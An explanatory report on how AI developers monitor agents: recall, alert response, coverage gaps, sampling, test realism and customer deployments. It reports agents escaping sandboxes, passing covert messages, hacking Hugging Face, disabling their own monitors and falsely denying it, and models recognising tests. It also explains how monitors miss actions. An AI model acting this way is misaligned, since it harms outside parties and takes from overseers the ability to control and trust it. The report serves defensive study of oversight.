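Reading an agent's reasoning can also make a monitor miss actions it should flag. Diario TI reports that METR examined an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and found that a monitor flagged about 1 percent of the agent's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50 percent when it couldn't. The reasoning apparently made the actions look justified. This is one incident, and it conflicts with the experiments in which reasoning improved detection. It suggests reviewing important work twice,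 once with the reasoning and once without, and investigating when the results differ.

Using several monitors is the natural compromise, and OpenAI has run different models, including older ones, over the same transcripts. Suppose a strong monitor catches 80 percent of bad runs and an older one catches 60 percent, and the developer investigates whenever either raises a flag. If their misses are unrelated, the pair catches 92 percent. If the older model catches only runs that the strong one also catches, the pair still catches 80 percent and the developer has more false alarms to investigate. The developer can measure what the older model adds by collecting bad runs that the strong monitor missed but that came to light some other way, such as through a complaint or a network log, and checking what share of them the older model flags.

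A developer with too little computing power to use its best monitor everywhere must also decide which agents should get it. The best monitor shouldn't automatically go to the most capable agents. What counts is how much harm the improvement in recall would prevent:

| Agents | Harm per missed violation | Recall, weak monitor | Recall, strong monitor | Harm prevented per violation by the strong monitor |
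|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agents | $10,000 | 40% | 80% | $4,000 |
| Office agents | $1,000 | 85% | 95% | $100 |

With these invented figures and equal numbers of violations, the developer should use the strong monitor on the research agents. But if those agents were so skilled that the strong monitor raised recall by less than one percentage point, it would be more useful on the office agents. The developer would then need another way to control the research agents, such as taking away their network access.

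### How OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access, but they found ways to reach the internet and to exchange messages through Artifactory, which supplies the sandboxes with software packages. Some then broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

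OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough dates to compare what the agents did with what the company noticed:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in Artifactory | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | Late that month, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
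| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Opened a security incident and began repairs |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and rebuilt their message board | Finished rebuilding Artifactory |
| 11 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | |
| 13–19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | A security alert led staff to start stopping the evaluation |
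| 20 July | | Investigators connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

The alert came eight days after agents entered Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. It came from OpenAI's ordinary cybersecurity monitoring, which had detected unusual use of Artifactory credentials. OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought in many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it hadn't switched them on for these evaluations.

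They would have had plenty of evidence to read. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead, while others recognised the hacking as unethical and refused to join. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that, as the run went on, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and passed data to each other without permission. A developer that had plotted weekly flags for this behaviour might have become worried before the evaluation started.

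Better detection alone would not have been enough, because people at OpenAI had seen some of the signs. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the messages another team had noticed in May, so they treated the outage as a fault in one service. They removed exposed credentials, rebuilt Artifactory and let the evaluations resume, and the agents were back on the internet the day the rebuild finished. The repair also wiped the message board, which had been some of the best evidence of what was happening. An alert should therefore go into a record that other teams can search, so that someone investigating an outage can find an odd observation from six weeks earlier.

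OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses with customers. In an evaluation it built after the incident, the usual ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. When OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer of agents' actions on some of the recorded runs, the reviewer flagged many dangerous steps. Developers may remove such safeguards when testing for dangerous abilities, to learn what the model can do without them, but this makes close monitoring of the test more important. Scientific American quotes OpenAI's early conclusion that it needed stronger "monitoring during internal testing".

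### A replay and a real case

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. In August, it said they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI reports that by October, the estimate was that the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach.

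The replay is weak evidence that the system would catch the next incident. OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved, so the replay partly tested the system on material used to improve it. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. The replay also can't show what people would have done with the alert or how many false alarms the same settings raise elsewhere. It does show that the transcripts contained enough evidence for an early alert and that the new system can process them fast enough to give one.

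A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Business Today attributes the opening to a misconfiguration. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

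In July, by comparison, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert. Nobody had prepared the September monitors for that month's event in detail, although OpenAI had been training them since the summer to recognise escapes to the internet. The September escape is only one case, and OpenAI could report it because the monitors caught it. An escape they missed would not appear in the company's account until somebody found it by other means.

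The September case also occurred in the part of the system with the fastest response. Only alerts from training the most advanced models can wake a responder at any hour. For other traffic, OpenAI alerts people during office hours, and for internal Codex use it has switched these urgent alerts off. Based on Diario TI's description, an evaluation like ExploitGym seems to fall under the office-hours rule. If so, an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is about twice the margin in the replay.

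### What to do with an alert

A developer has several possible responses, which differ in how much they interrupt:

| Response | What it prevents | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate while the run continues | Nothing immediately | The investigator's time |
| Block one action | That action, if the check comes before it | A short delay |
| Revoke access to a tool, network or account | Further use of that access | The agent may be unable to finish |
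| Pause the run | All further actions, while keeping the work | Idle machines and a late result |
| Stop the run | All further actions | Lost work |

The precision of each stage helps determine which response it should trigger. In the example at the start, the reviewer flags about 80 innocent runs for each bad one. If each wrongful pause costs $500, pausing every run the reviewer flags is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about $40,000 of harm per bad run. After the investigator's check, fewer than two innocent runs remain for each bad one, so the threshold falls to about $900. A developer could remove network access when the reviewer flags a run, if the agent can manage without it for a while, and pause only the runs that the investigator confirms.

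Revoking access works only if the developer knows what access the agent has. In July, agents had collected credentials from several places and shared them, so stopping one run would have left other agents with working credentials. After an incident like this, the developer has to replace every credential the agents could have read and check which other runs received any of them.

Some responses apply to more than one run. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model and delayed other large training runs. Such measures are expensive, but they are the only ones that help when the fault is in the model and therefore in every copy of it.

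Alerts that come after an action can't replace safeguards that block it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists such safeguards, along with sandboxes, as defences separate from monitoring. Alerts are most useful against harm that builds up over hours or days, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### False alarms and delay

OpenAI says it can't keep urgent alerts on around the clock for all its work because of false alarms. If the 10 million transcripts in the example are one week's work, people receive 215 cases a week, or one every 47 minutes, day and night. Nearly two-thirds are false alarms. People woken that often soon begin to dismiss alerts without reading them, and the recall of the whole system then depends on how tired they are.

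The developer can instead wake people only for the few cases where an hour's delay would matter, and leave the rest for the morning. The investigator then has to judge how urgent a case is, as well as whether the agent did something wrong. For example, an agent using somebody else's password on an outside system would justify waking someone, while invented figures in a report could wait until people are at work.

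Delays also occur before anyone receives an alert. NDTV Profit reports that for advanced training and internal Codex use, OpenAI's reviewer runs when the agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work to make room for more. If an agent works for three hours without doing either, bad behaviour in the first minute could go unreviewed until the end. OpenAI is therefore moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

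Under the rules OpenAI introduced after July, people who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the right default, because an unclear case leads to a pause instead of a longer discussion. If checks run every 30 minutes, the alert takes another 15 to arrive, and the responder uses the full 30, an agent could continue for 75 minutes after its first bad action. That would have been early enough to protect Hugging Face, but it would be far too late for an agent that was copying out private files.

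The rule also assumes that somebody responds. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. An automatic pause would reduce the need for people to respond at night, but false alarms would then waste machine time instead of waking staff. If two false critical alerts a week each halted a training run for ten hours until someone came to work, the run would lose about 12 percent of its time. Staff under pressure to finish the run would have a strong reason to raise the alert threshold or turn the safeguard off.

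Someone also has to decide when work may start again. OpenAI's revised process specifies who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those rules would have mattered on 8 July. Before approving a restart, that person should know how the agent got out, whether other runs used the same route, and whether the monitors now cover the work about to resume. The records should be copied before any repair begins, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence needed to answer these questions.

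## Measuring what the monitoring misses

Before letting agents resume work after an incident, a developer would want to know how much misbehaviour its monitors miss. It can't work this out by counting alerts, because missed misbehaviour doesn't trigger any. If people confirm 12 violations in a month, the true total is 15 if the developer catches 80 percent of violations, but 240 if it catches 5 percent. A drop to 6 confirmed violations the next month could mean that the agents improved or that the monitors got worse.

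The developer has to measure its monitoring separately from its agents. It needs to know how much of the agents' activity the monitors read, how much of the misbehaviour in that activity reaches a person who acts on it, and how long that takes.

### Coverage

The hard part of calculating coverage is counting all the runs. A developer that counts only the deployments its monitoring team knows about can report 100 percent coverage while missing any that nobody registered. A more reliable total comes from the servers that run the models, because every internal agent has to send its requests there. The developer can then match those requests against the monitors' records and investigate any without a match.

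A single coverage figure can also hide a large gap. The figures in this example are invented:

| Deployment | Runs | Coverage | Serious violations | Violations that monitors read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9,000,000 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| Internal coding | 900,000 | 99% | 10 | 10 |
| Evaluations | 100,000 | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 99% | 100 | 60 |

The monitors covered 99 percent of the runs but only 60 percent of the violations, because half the violations happened in evaluations. Real gaps have followed a similar pattern. The attack on Hugging Face came from evaluations for which OpenAI hadn't switched on its chain-of-thought monitors. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's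 internal monitoring that summer and found gaps, including about 10 percent of coding traffic that may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

### When agents leave work unmonitored

Agents can themselves reduce monitoring coverage. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened its monitoring during ordinary coding jobs. One was the agent that turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in the other case, an agent copying code from another project left a program without its monitor and then told the user it had not done so. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching new work with its monitoring switched off. The agents themselves were still monitored,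 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

The first case is a reason to define coverage strictly. A developer that counted every run a monitor had read would have recorded full coverage even though the alerts reached no one. Developers should count a run as covered only if an alert about it would reach someone. They can check this by regularly sending a harmless test alert from each deployment.

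OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for what the agents did. They may have followed their instructions too zealously without understanding why monitoring matters. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company calls this "benign" over-persistence. Or the models may tend to avoid monitoring in particular. In both jobs, the agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them, which fits the first explanation. The false denial is more worrying, though agents have also misreported failures that had nothing to do with monitoring.

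OpenAI plans to investigate by running paired evaluations, rerunning the agents from the same point, and examining their activations. A pair could give an agent the same job twice, with instructions that seem to conflict with keeping a monitor in one version and with keeping a program that counts visitors in the other. An overzealous agent should remove both about equally often, while an agent that tends to avoid monitoring should remove the monitor more often.

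How a developer should interpret its coverage depends on whether violations are more common in the runs it doesn't monitor. A developer that monitors 95 percent of runs and detects 80 percent of the violations in them catches 76 percent of all violations if the unmonitored runs are typical. If violations are five times as common in the unmonitored runs, it catches only 63 percent. A tendency among agents to avoid monitoring would make such a difference more likely.

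OpenAI has told the automatic reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a "monitoring safety case", an argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work, and to automatically stop work that doesn't meet this requirement. The second measure should be more reliable because it applies no matter why monitoring is missing.

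### Recall through the whole pipeline

Developers test their monitors on constructed transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. GovAI examined what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about these tests and concluded that it doesn't let outsiders judge how well either company's offline monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the constructed transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters may discard some flagged transcripts, and reviewers may dismiss others.

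The difference can be large, as an invented test with 100 constructed transcripts shows:

| Stage | Transcripts left | Share that passed this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the transcript | 90 | 90% |
| Later filters send it to a person | 60 | 67% |
| The person escalates it | 45 | 75% |

The monitor has a recall of 90 percent, but the full pipeline has a recall of 45 percent on the activity that reaches the monitor. If only 80 percent of agent activity reaches it, the developer catches 36 percent of violations. Someone who used the monitor's recall instead of the pipeline's would expect the developer to catch 72 percent.

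GovAI makes five recommendations. Companies should report:

1. the monitored share of model outputs for each type of deployment;
2. the share of constructed transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review, which is 60 percent in the example;
3. the share of those that reviewers escalate, here 75 percent;
4. the time between an attack and its detection.

The fifth is to make the constructed attacks similar to real ones, since otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

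To test human reviewers fairly, a developer has to put constructed transcripts in their normal queue without marking them, because reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual. The developer should reveal the test as soon as a reviewer escalates the case, before anyone stops real work because of it.

The developer should count a case as caught only when it reaches somebody with the authority to stop the agent, because people who see a case may not report it. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* reports, for example, that the OpenAI staff who saw agents misbehaving in May 2026 failed to raise the alarm.

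### Time to detection

An incident can continue long after a monitor flags it. In September, OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to flag the model that used DNS to reach the internet, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the case, according to an OpenAI account that David Rein of METR links to in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026). A developer should therefore record when the agent acted, when a monitor flagged it, when a person began reviewing it and when the run stopped.

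Average detection times are misleading because they include only the cases that someone has found. Suppose agents commit ten violations on the same day. The developer finds six after an hour, two after 30 days and the other two never. A week later, it knows about six violations and reports an average detection time of one hour. After two months, it knows about eight, and the average has risen to seven and a half days, which still excludes the two violations it never finds.

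Similarly, if OpenAI had published its June 2026 incidents in July, the list would have omitted the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which its security team documented only in August. A better measure is the share of constructed attacks that the pipeline detects within an hour, a day and a week. The developer knows when each attack began, and undetected attacks lower the share instead of being left out.

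Public accounts of incidents should also distinguish the date of the action from the date of its discovery. The Korea Times dates the second of OpenAI's October cases to 6 October, while The Pulse of NH says OpenAI discovered it that day. Readers of those reports can't tell whether detection took minutes or days.

### What a random sample can show

Constructed attacks measure how well the pipeline handles cases the developer has thought of. To look for others, the developer can review a random sample of real transcripts, but this works poorly for rare misbehaviour. If the sampling rate is *s* and there are *k* bad transcripts, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

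1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

At the 0.2 percent rate that Anthropic reportedly uses for some of its internal traffic, 100 bad transcripts would give the company an 18 percent chance of sampling any of them, and a 95 percent chance would take about 1,500. Higher rates change this considerably:

| Sampling rate | Chance of sampling any of 100 bad transcripts | Bad transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
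| 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 1% | 63% | about 300 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 20% | almost 100% | 14 |

These figures are correct only if the reviewer recognises every bad transcript in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, sampling 0.2 percent of transcripts is equivalent to sampling 0.1 percent with a reviewer who misses none, and the agents would have to produce about 3,000 bad transcripts for the reviewer to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

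A developer that checks *n* random transcripts and finds no bad ones can say, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than about 3/*n* of all transcripts are bad. If a share *b* of all transcripts were bad, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *b*)^*n*, which is about 5 percent when *b* is 3/*n*.

If a developer reviews a random sample of 2,000 from a million transcripts and finds no misbehaviour, it can be 95 percent confident that the misbehaviour rate is below about 0.15 percent, or 1,500 transcripts. To rule out 10 or more bad transcripts with the same confidence, it would have to review about 26 percent of the million. The limit applies only to misbehaviour that the reviewer would recognise, and only to the period the sample covers. If an update changes the agents, the developer needs a new sample.

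The developer can learn more from the same number of reviews by concentrating them where harm would be greatest. Suppose 20,000 of the million transcripts come from agents with access to sensitive systems. A random sample of 2,000 would include only about 40 of these, so even if the developer found no bad transcripts, the upper limit for this group would be about 1,400. If the developer devoted half of its reviews to these agents and still found none, that limit would fall to 60, but the limit for all the other agents would roughly double, from 1,500 to 2,900.

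Sampling the transcripts that a monitor didn't flag also gives a direct estimate of its recall. For example, reviewers might confirm 80 of the monitor's alerts, then audit 5,000 of a million unflagged transcripts and find two bad ones. That suggests the monitor missed about 400 bad ones, for a recall of 17 percent. Because this estimate depends on only two cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall runs from about 5 to 62 percent. If each audit takes half an hour, even this rough estimate takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work.

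### When employees and the monitor agree

According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI argues that this reveals little about what the monitor misses if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Biologists have a method, called capture-recapture, that helps to assess this claim. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second group. The share of marked fish in the second group is an estimate of the share they caught the first time. For misbehaviour, the monitor's confirmed alerts are the first catch and employees' reports are the second:

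estimated total = flagged by the monitor × reported by employees / found by both.

If the monitor flagged 90 bad runs and employees reported 20, 15 of which the monitor had also flagged, the estimated total is 90 × 20 / 15 = 120. This suggests that the monitor missed about 30. If it had flagged all 20 reported runs, the estimate would be 90, which would suggest that it missed none.

Chance matters even in the best case, because a monitor with a recall of only 86 percent would flag all 20 of the reported runs about one time in 20. But the more serious problem is that the formula assumes independence. The runs that employees report must be no easier for the monitor to catch than the others, and this is doubtful when some misbehaviour is much more obvious than the rest:

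| Misbehaviour | Bad runs | Flagged by the monitor | Reported by employees | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Subtle | 240 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 90 | 20 | 20 |

The formula again gives 90, but there are 300 bad runs, so the monitor's recall is 30 percent. The estimate is wrong because the employees and the monitor noticed the same kind of misbehaviour, not because anyone made an error in collecting the data.

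OpenAI's comparison is a useful minimum test, and its monitor passed. A monitor that missed things employees noticed in passing would be a poor one. To estimate recall, the developer needs a second source that finds cases for different reasons than the monitor does. Network logs may be suitable for uploads and break-ins. Random audits are best in principle, because chance alone decides which runs they include, but they find few cases.

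Sources can also be too different. If the monitor mostly catches false reports and the network logs mostly show forbidden connections, few cases will appear in both, and the formula will overestimate the total. Estimating each kind of misbehaviour separately reduces both problems, if each kind has enough cases.

### How realistic constructed transcripts are

A developer can produce as many constructed transcripts as it needs, and it knows which ones are bad. It can take a real, honest transcript and rewrite a few steps so that the agent does something harmful. The setting is then realistic, but the new steps may not fit the rest. For example, a file may appear before the agent has created it. The developer can also have a model act out the misbehaviour in a closed environment. This gives a consistent transcript, but the agent is only following an instruction, as with the staged lies used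 to train probes.

The mix of violations in a test affects the measured recall as much as the quality of the monitor does. A monitor that catches 98 percent of obvious violations and 40 percent of subtle ones has a recall of 86 percent on a test in which four-fifths of the violations are obvious. If four-fifths of real violations are subtle, its recall in practice is 52 percent. Since nobody knows the real mix, developers should publish recall for each kind of violation.

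A monitor may also react to signs that a transcript is artificial. The developer can check this by constructing honest transcripts in the same way as the harmful ones. Suppose the monitor flags 90 percent of the constructed harmful transcripts, 30 percent of the constructed honest ones and 3 percent of real honest ones. The gap between the last two figures means that the monitor is reacting partly to how the transcripts were made, so it probably flags less than 90 percent of real attacks.

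OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves without being told to. An auditor changes the task or its environment, observes the model's response and adjusts its next attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would have detected the behaviour. However, finding a failure after thousands of attempts shows only that it is possible, not how often it happens in ordinary work.

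### Tests based on real work

To estimate how often models misbehave, OpenAI also builds tests from real conversations. It removes identifying details and has a new model continue each conversation from the same point. For agents, a second model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the project's files and the record of the original session. The comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 coding tasks used this method.

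*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, compares such forecasts with what happened after release. It focuses on types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was more accurate than the previous model's production rates in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate than deliberately challenging prompts in 4 of 4. This is promising, but if the simulation and the previous model's rates were equally accurate, the simulation would still win at least 8 of 11 comparisons about one time in nine.

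These tests are better at measuring agents than monitors. If the same monitor counts violations in the simulation and in production, the two rates can match exactly even though both leave out violations the monitor can't recognise. The developer should therefore have people audit some of the simulated runs, including some in which the monitor found no violations.

### Models that recognise tests

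Realism matters more for tests of agents than for tests of monitors, because an agent that recognises a test may change its behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study with Apollo Research of what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somemight grade or oversee it, beyond what the task mentions. This includes suspecting a test and considering that a monitor may be reading.

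The researchers studied part of the training of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, before it had received any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote about being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training included no such tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on tests of ability. In one test it rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning wasn't the cause.

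In several of the tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high even as the model became more aware of oversight. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, later training cut metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

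Metagaming also appeared in real use, in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of responses in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These are minimum figures because they count only cases that a monitor flagged and people then confirmed. They leave out any metagaming that the monitor missed or that the models didn't write down.

OpenAI reported in late 2026 that models that often engaged in metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. The company thinks this may depend on how a model interprets the test's purpose. A model might treat a warning as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, so developers could still use the test to rank them.

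Estimates of a monitor's recall based on test results can be wrong if the agent behaves differently in production. If an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of test runs and the monitor catches misbehaviour in 0.5 percent of production runs, the recall appears to be 50 percent. But if the true rate of misbehaviour in production is 0.6 percent, the recall is 83 percent, and if the true rate is 2 percent, the recall is 25 percent.

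Models will probably get better at recognising tests. OpenAI says that one generation of models may easily identify test environments that the previous generation found realistic, and that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal even a test based on real work. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume future versions of Astra will always know when they are in a test. Redwood Research has published a similar argument that current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers' reports suggest, partly because models probably recognise them as tests.

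If an agent commits a violation in a test it recognises, the violation is still evidence of what the agent will do in some circumstances. A clean result is harder to interpret. Audits of ordinary work avoid this problem because there is no test to recognise, but they are too slow to find rare violations.

### What outside reviews can add

Outside reviewers can build tests that the developer hasn't seen and so hasn't tuned its monitors to pass. They also have less reason to choose easy tests. How much they can establish depends on their access and on what they are allowed to publish.

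METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's premises and could consult its code, documents and some of its technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

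OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the faults that affected its safeguards in production, but they had not verified this. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review. The review is therefore good evidence about the old system but only indirect evidence about the one OpenAI described in October.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report had much narrower access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. According to Diario TI, METR concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say it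 redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change during the company's review.

Reviewers who see only a developer's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't measure recall. To do that, they would need to run their own constructed transcripts through the live pipeline, without warning the people who read the alerts, and count how many led to action. They would also need to repeat the test after each major change to the agents or monitors.

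## Monitoring agents that customers run

When customers run the agents, a developer depends on them for evidence, much as outside reviewers depend on the developer. For example, a travel company might build a booking agent on another firm's AI model. The model's developer receives text and returns the next step, such as an instruction to buy a ticket. The travel company's software then makes the purchase, so the developer may never learn whether it went through or whether a person had approved it.

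### Who holds the evidence

How much the developer can see depends mainly on how the customer accesses the model. In the last arrangement below, the customer downloads the model's parameters, or weights, and runs the model on machines it owns or rents.

| Arrangement | Transcript | Chain of thought and activations | Telemetry | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product hosted by the developer | Developer and customer | Developer | Developer | Either |
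| API used by another firm's software | That firm; the developer has separate requests | Developer | Mostly that firm | That firm; the developer can refuse further requests |
| API account with no data retention | Customer | Developer, only during processing | Mostly the customer | Customer; the developer can refuse further requests |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

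According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep this content. It may still hold some encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours, but only to process repeated prompts faster. With zero data retention, a developer can still use a probe to score activations while the model runs, but it can't go back and apply a better probe to earlier work because it no longer has the transcript.

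Downloaded weights leave the developer with no evidence at all. It also can't withdraw a faulty model from people who already have a copy.

### Stopping a customer's agent

OpenAI now monitors some of the agents that customers build on its API. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reads a model's reasoning and actions in situations where mistakes would matter, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The protection depends on how the customer's software connects to the model, so two nearly identical agents could be protected very differently. If the software uses the Responses API and preserves the conversation in a way that OpenAI can follow, the system can block further steps. Otherwise, it can only send alerts. The system doesn't cover requests made through another interface, Chat Completions, although other safety checks still apply to them.

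The review happens while the agent keeps working, so OpenAI can block later steps but can't undo earlier ones. A script that the agent has already started on the customer's computer may also keep running.

Customers can arrange to receive the alerts automatically. An alert gives at most a category of concern, and it may omit the category if the account has zero data retention. To find out what happened, the customer has to match the alert to its own records. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, so it advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. Its guide doesn't give a recall or a false-positive rate. A customer could roughly estimate recall by having an agent break its instructions in a test project with dummy data and counting what share of the violations produce an alert.

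### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues examine three ways of learning what agents do after release. They call for more research into these measures, not immediate adoption.

An agent identifier shows the other party in an interaction that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. For example, a booking agent's request to a bank could carry a unique number linked to a record of the agent's user, developer and permissions. If customers later reported a scam, a regulator could trace the payment to the company running the agent and ask it to investigate. The identifier makes a complaint much easier to act on, though it doesn't detect the scam. If OpenAI's agents had attached one to their posts on the German wiki, the wiki's owner could have told the company which runs to examine.

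Identifiers work only if the company running the agent attaches them and websites and banks check them. An agent could still use a website as a person would and leave the identifier out. A bank could refuse agents without identifiers, but it would need a reliable way to tell them apart from people. A detailed record may also compromise privacy by revealing who the user is and what they want. And if useful services accept only agents from approved companies, customers may have to use those agents even when they are a poor fit or collect too much data.

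Real-time monitoring is best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out personal data, because the monitor has to decide immediately. The company running the agent can usually do this alone. It doesn't have to store what it reads, so the loss of privacy can be fairly small. To detect problems that involve several agents, such as price-fixing, the company would have to combine data on their activity and might need data from other companies.

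Activity logs can reveal harm that no single action shows. For example, Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire, where a bias might become visible only after many decisions. The company running the agent and the services the agent uses would have to keep records, perhaps long after the agent has finished. These logs pose the greatest privacy risk, because an agent that handles someone's email, shopping and banking leaves a detailed record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues suggest giving investigators only as much as they need, starting with totals and allowing access to named users' records only for a strong reason.

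Developers have adopted parts of this programme. OpenAI monitors API customers in close to real time, and both OpenAI and Anthropic keep logs for some customers. Identifiers are harder to introduce because many outside services have to recognise them. In 2025, OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests, which lets a website verify that they come from OpenAI's service. But the signature doesn't identify the user or the agent's permissions. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support standards for identifiers and to work with developers to understand how agents behave in use.

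None of these measures works well for downloaded weights unless the person running the model cooperates. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could notice very large deployments and ask for proof of monitoring, and that banks and other services could demand identifiers. Relying on cloud companies would miss agents on private computers, and it would let a handful of companies see much of society's activity. A milder option is for courts and regulators to be more lenient toward users who adopt the measures when something goes wrong.

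### Reviewing data that staff can't read

Developers disagree about whether monitoring requires them to keep customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic admits this is unpopular but considers it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

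A monitor that assesses each request separately can miss an attack, because each request may look harmless alone. Suppose one account in 10,000 is preparing a cyberattack, and an account makes five requests, each of which an attacker is three times as likely to make as an ordinary user. After one request, the probability that the account is preparing an attack is about 0.03 percent. After all five, it is 2.4 percent if the requests are independent evidence, which is enough to justify a closer look.

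OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, gives the monitor this history without showing it to staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) sets out the design:

1. The customer's prompts and the model's responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores them, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
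2. An automated system reads related interactions together and looks for patterns of risk.
3. If it finds one, OpenAI receives the category and severity but none of the text.
4. The customer receives the full alert, investigates with its own records and can choose to share them with OpenAI.

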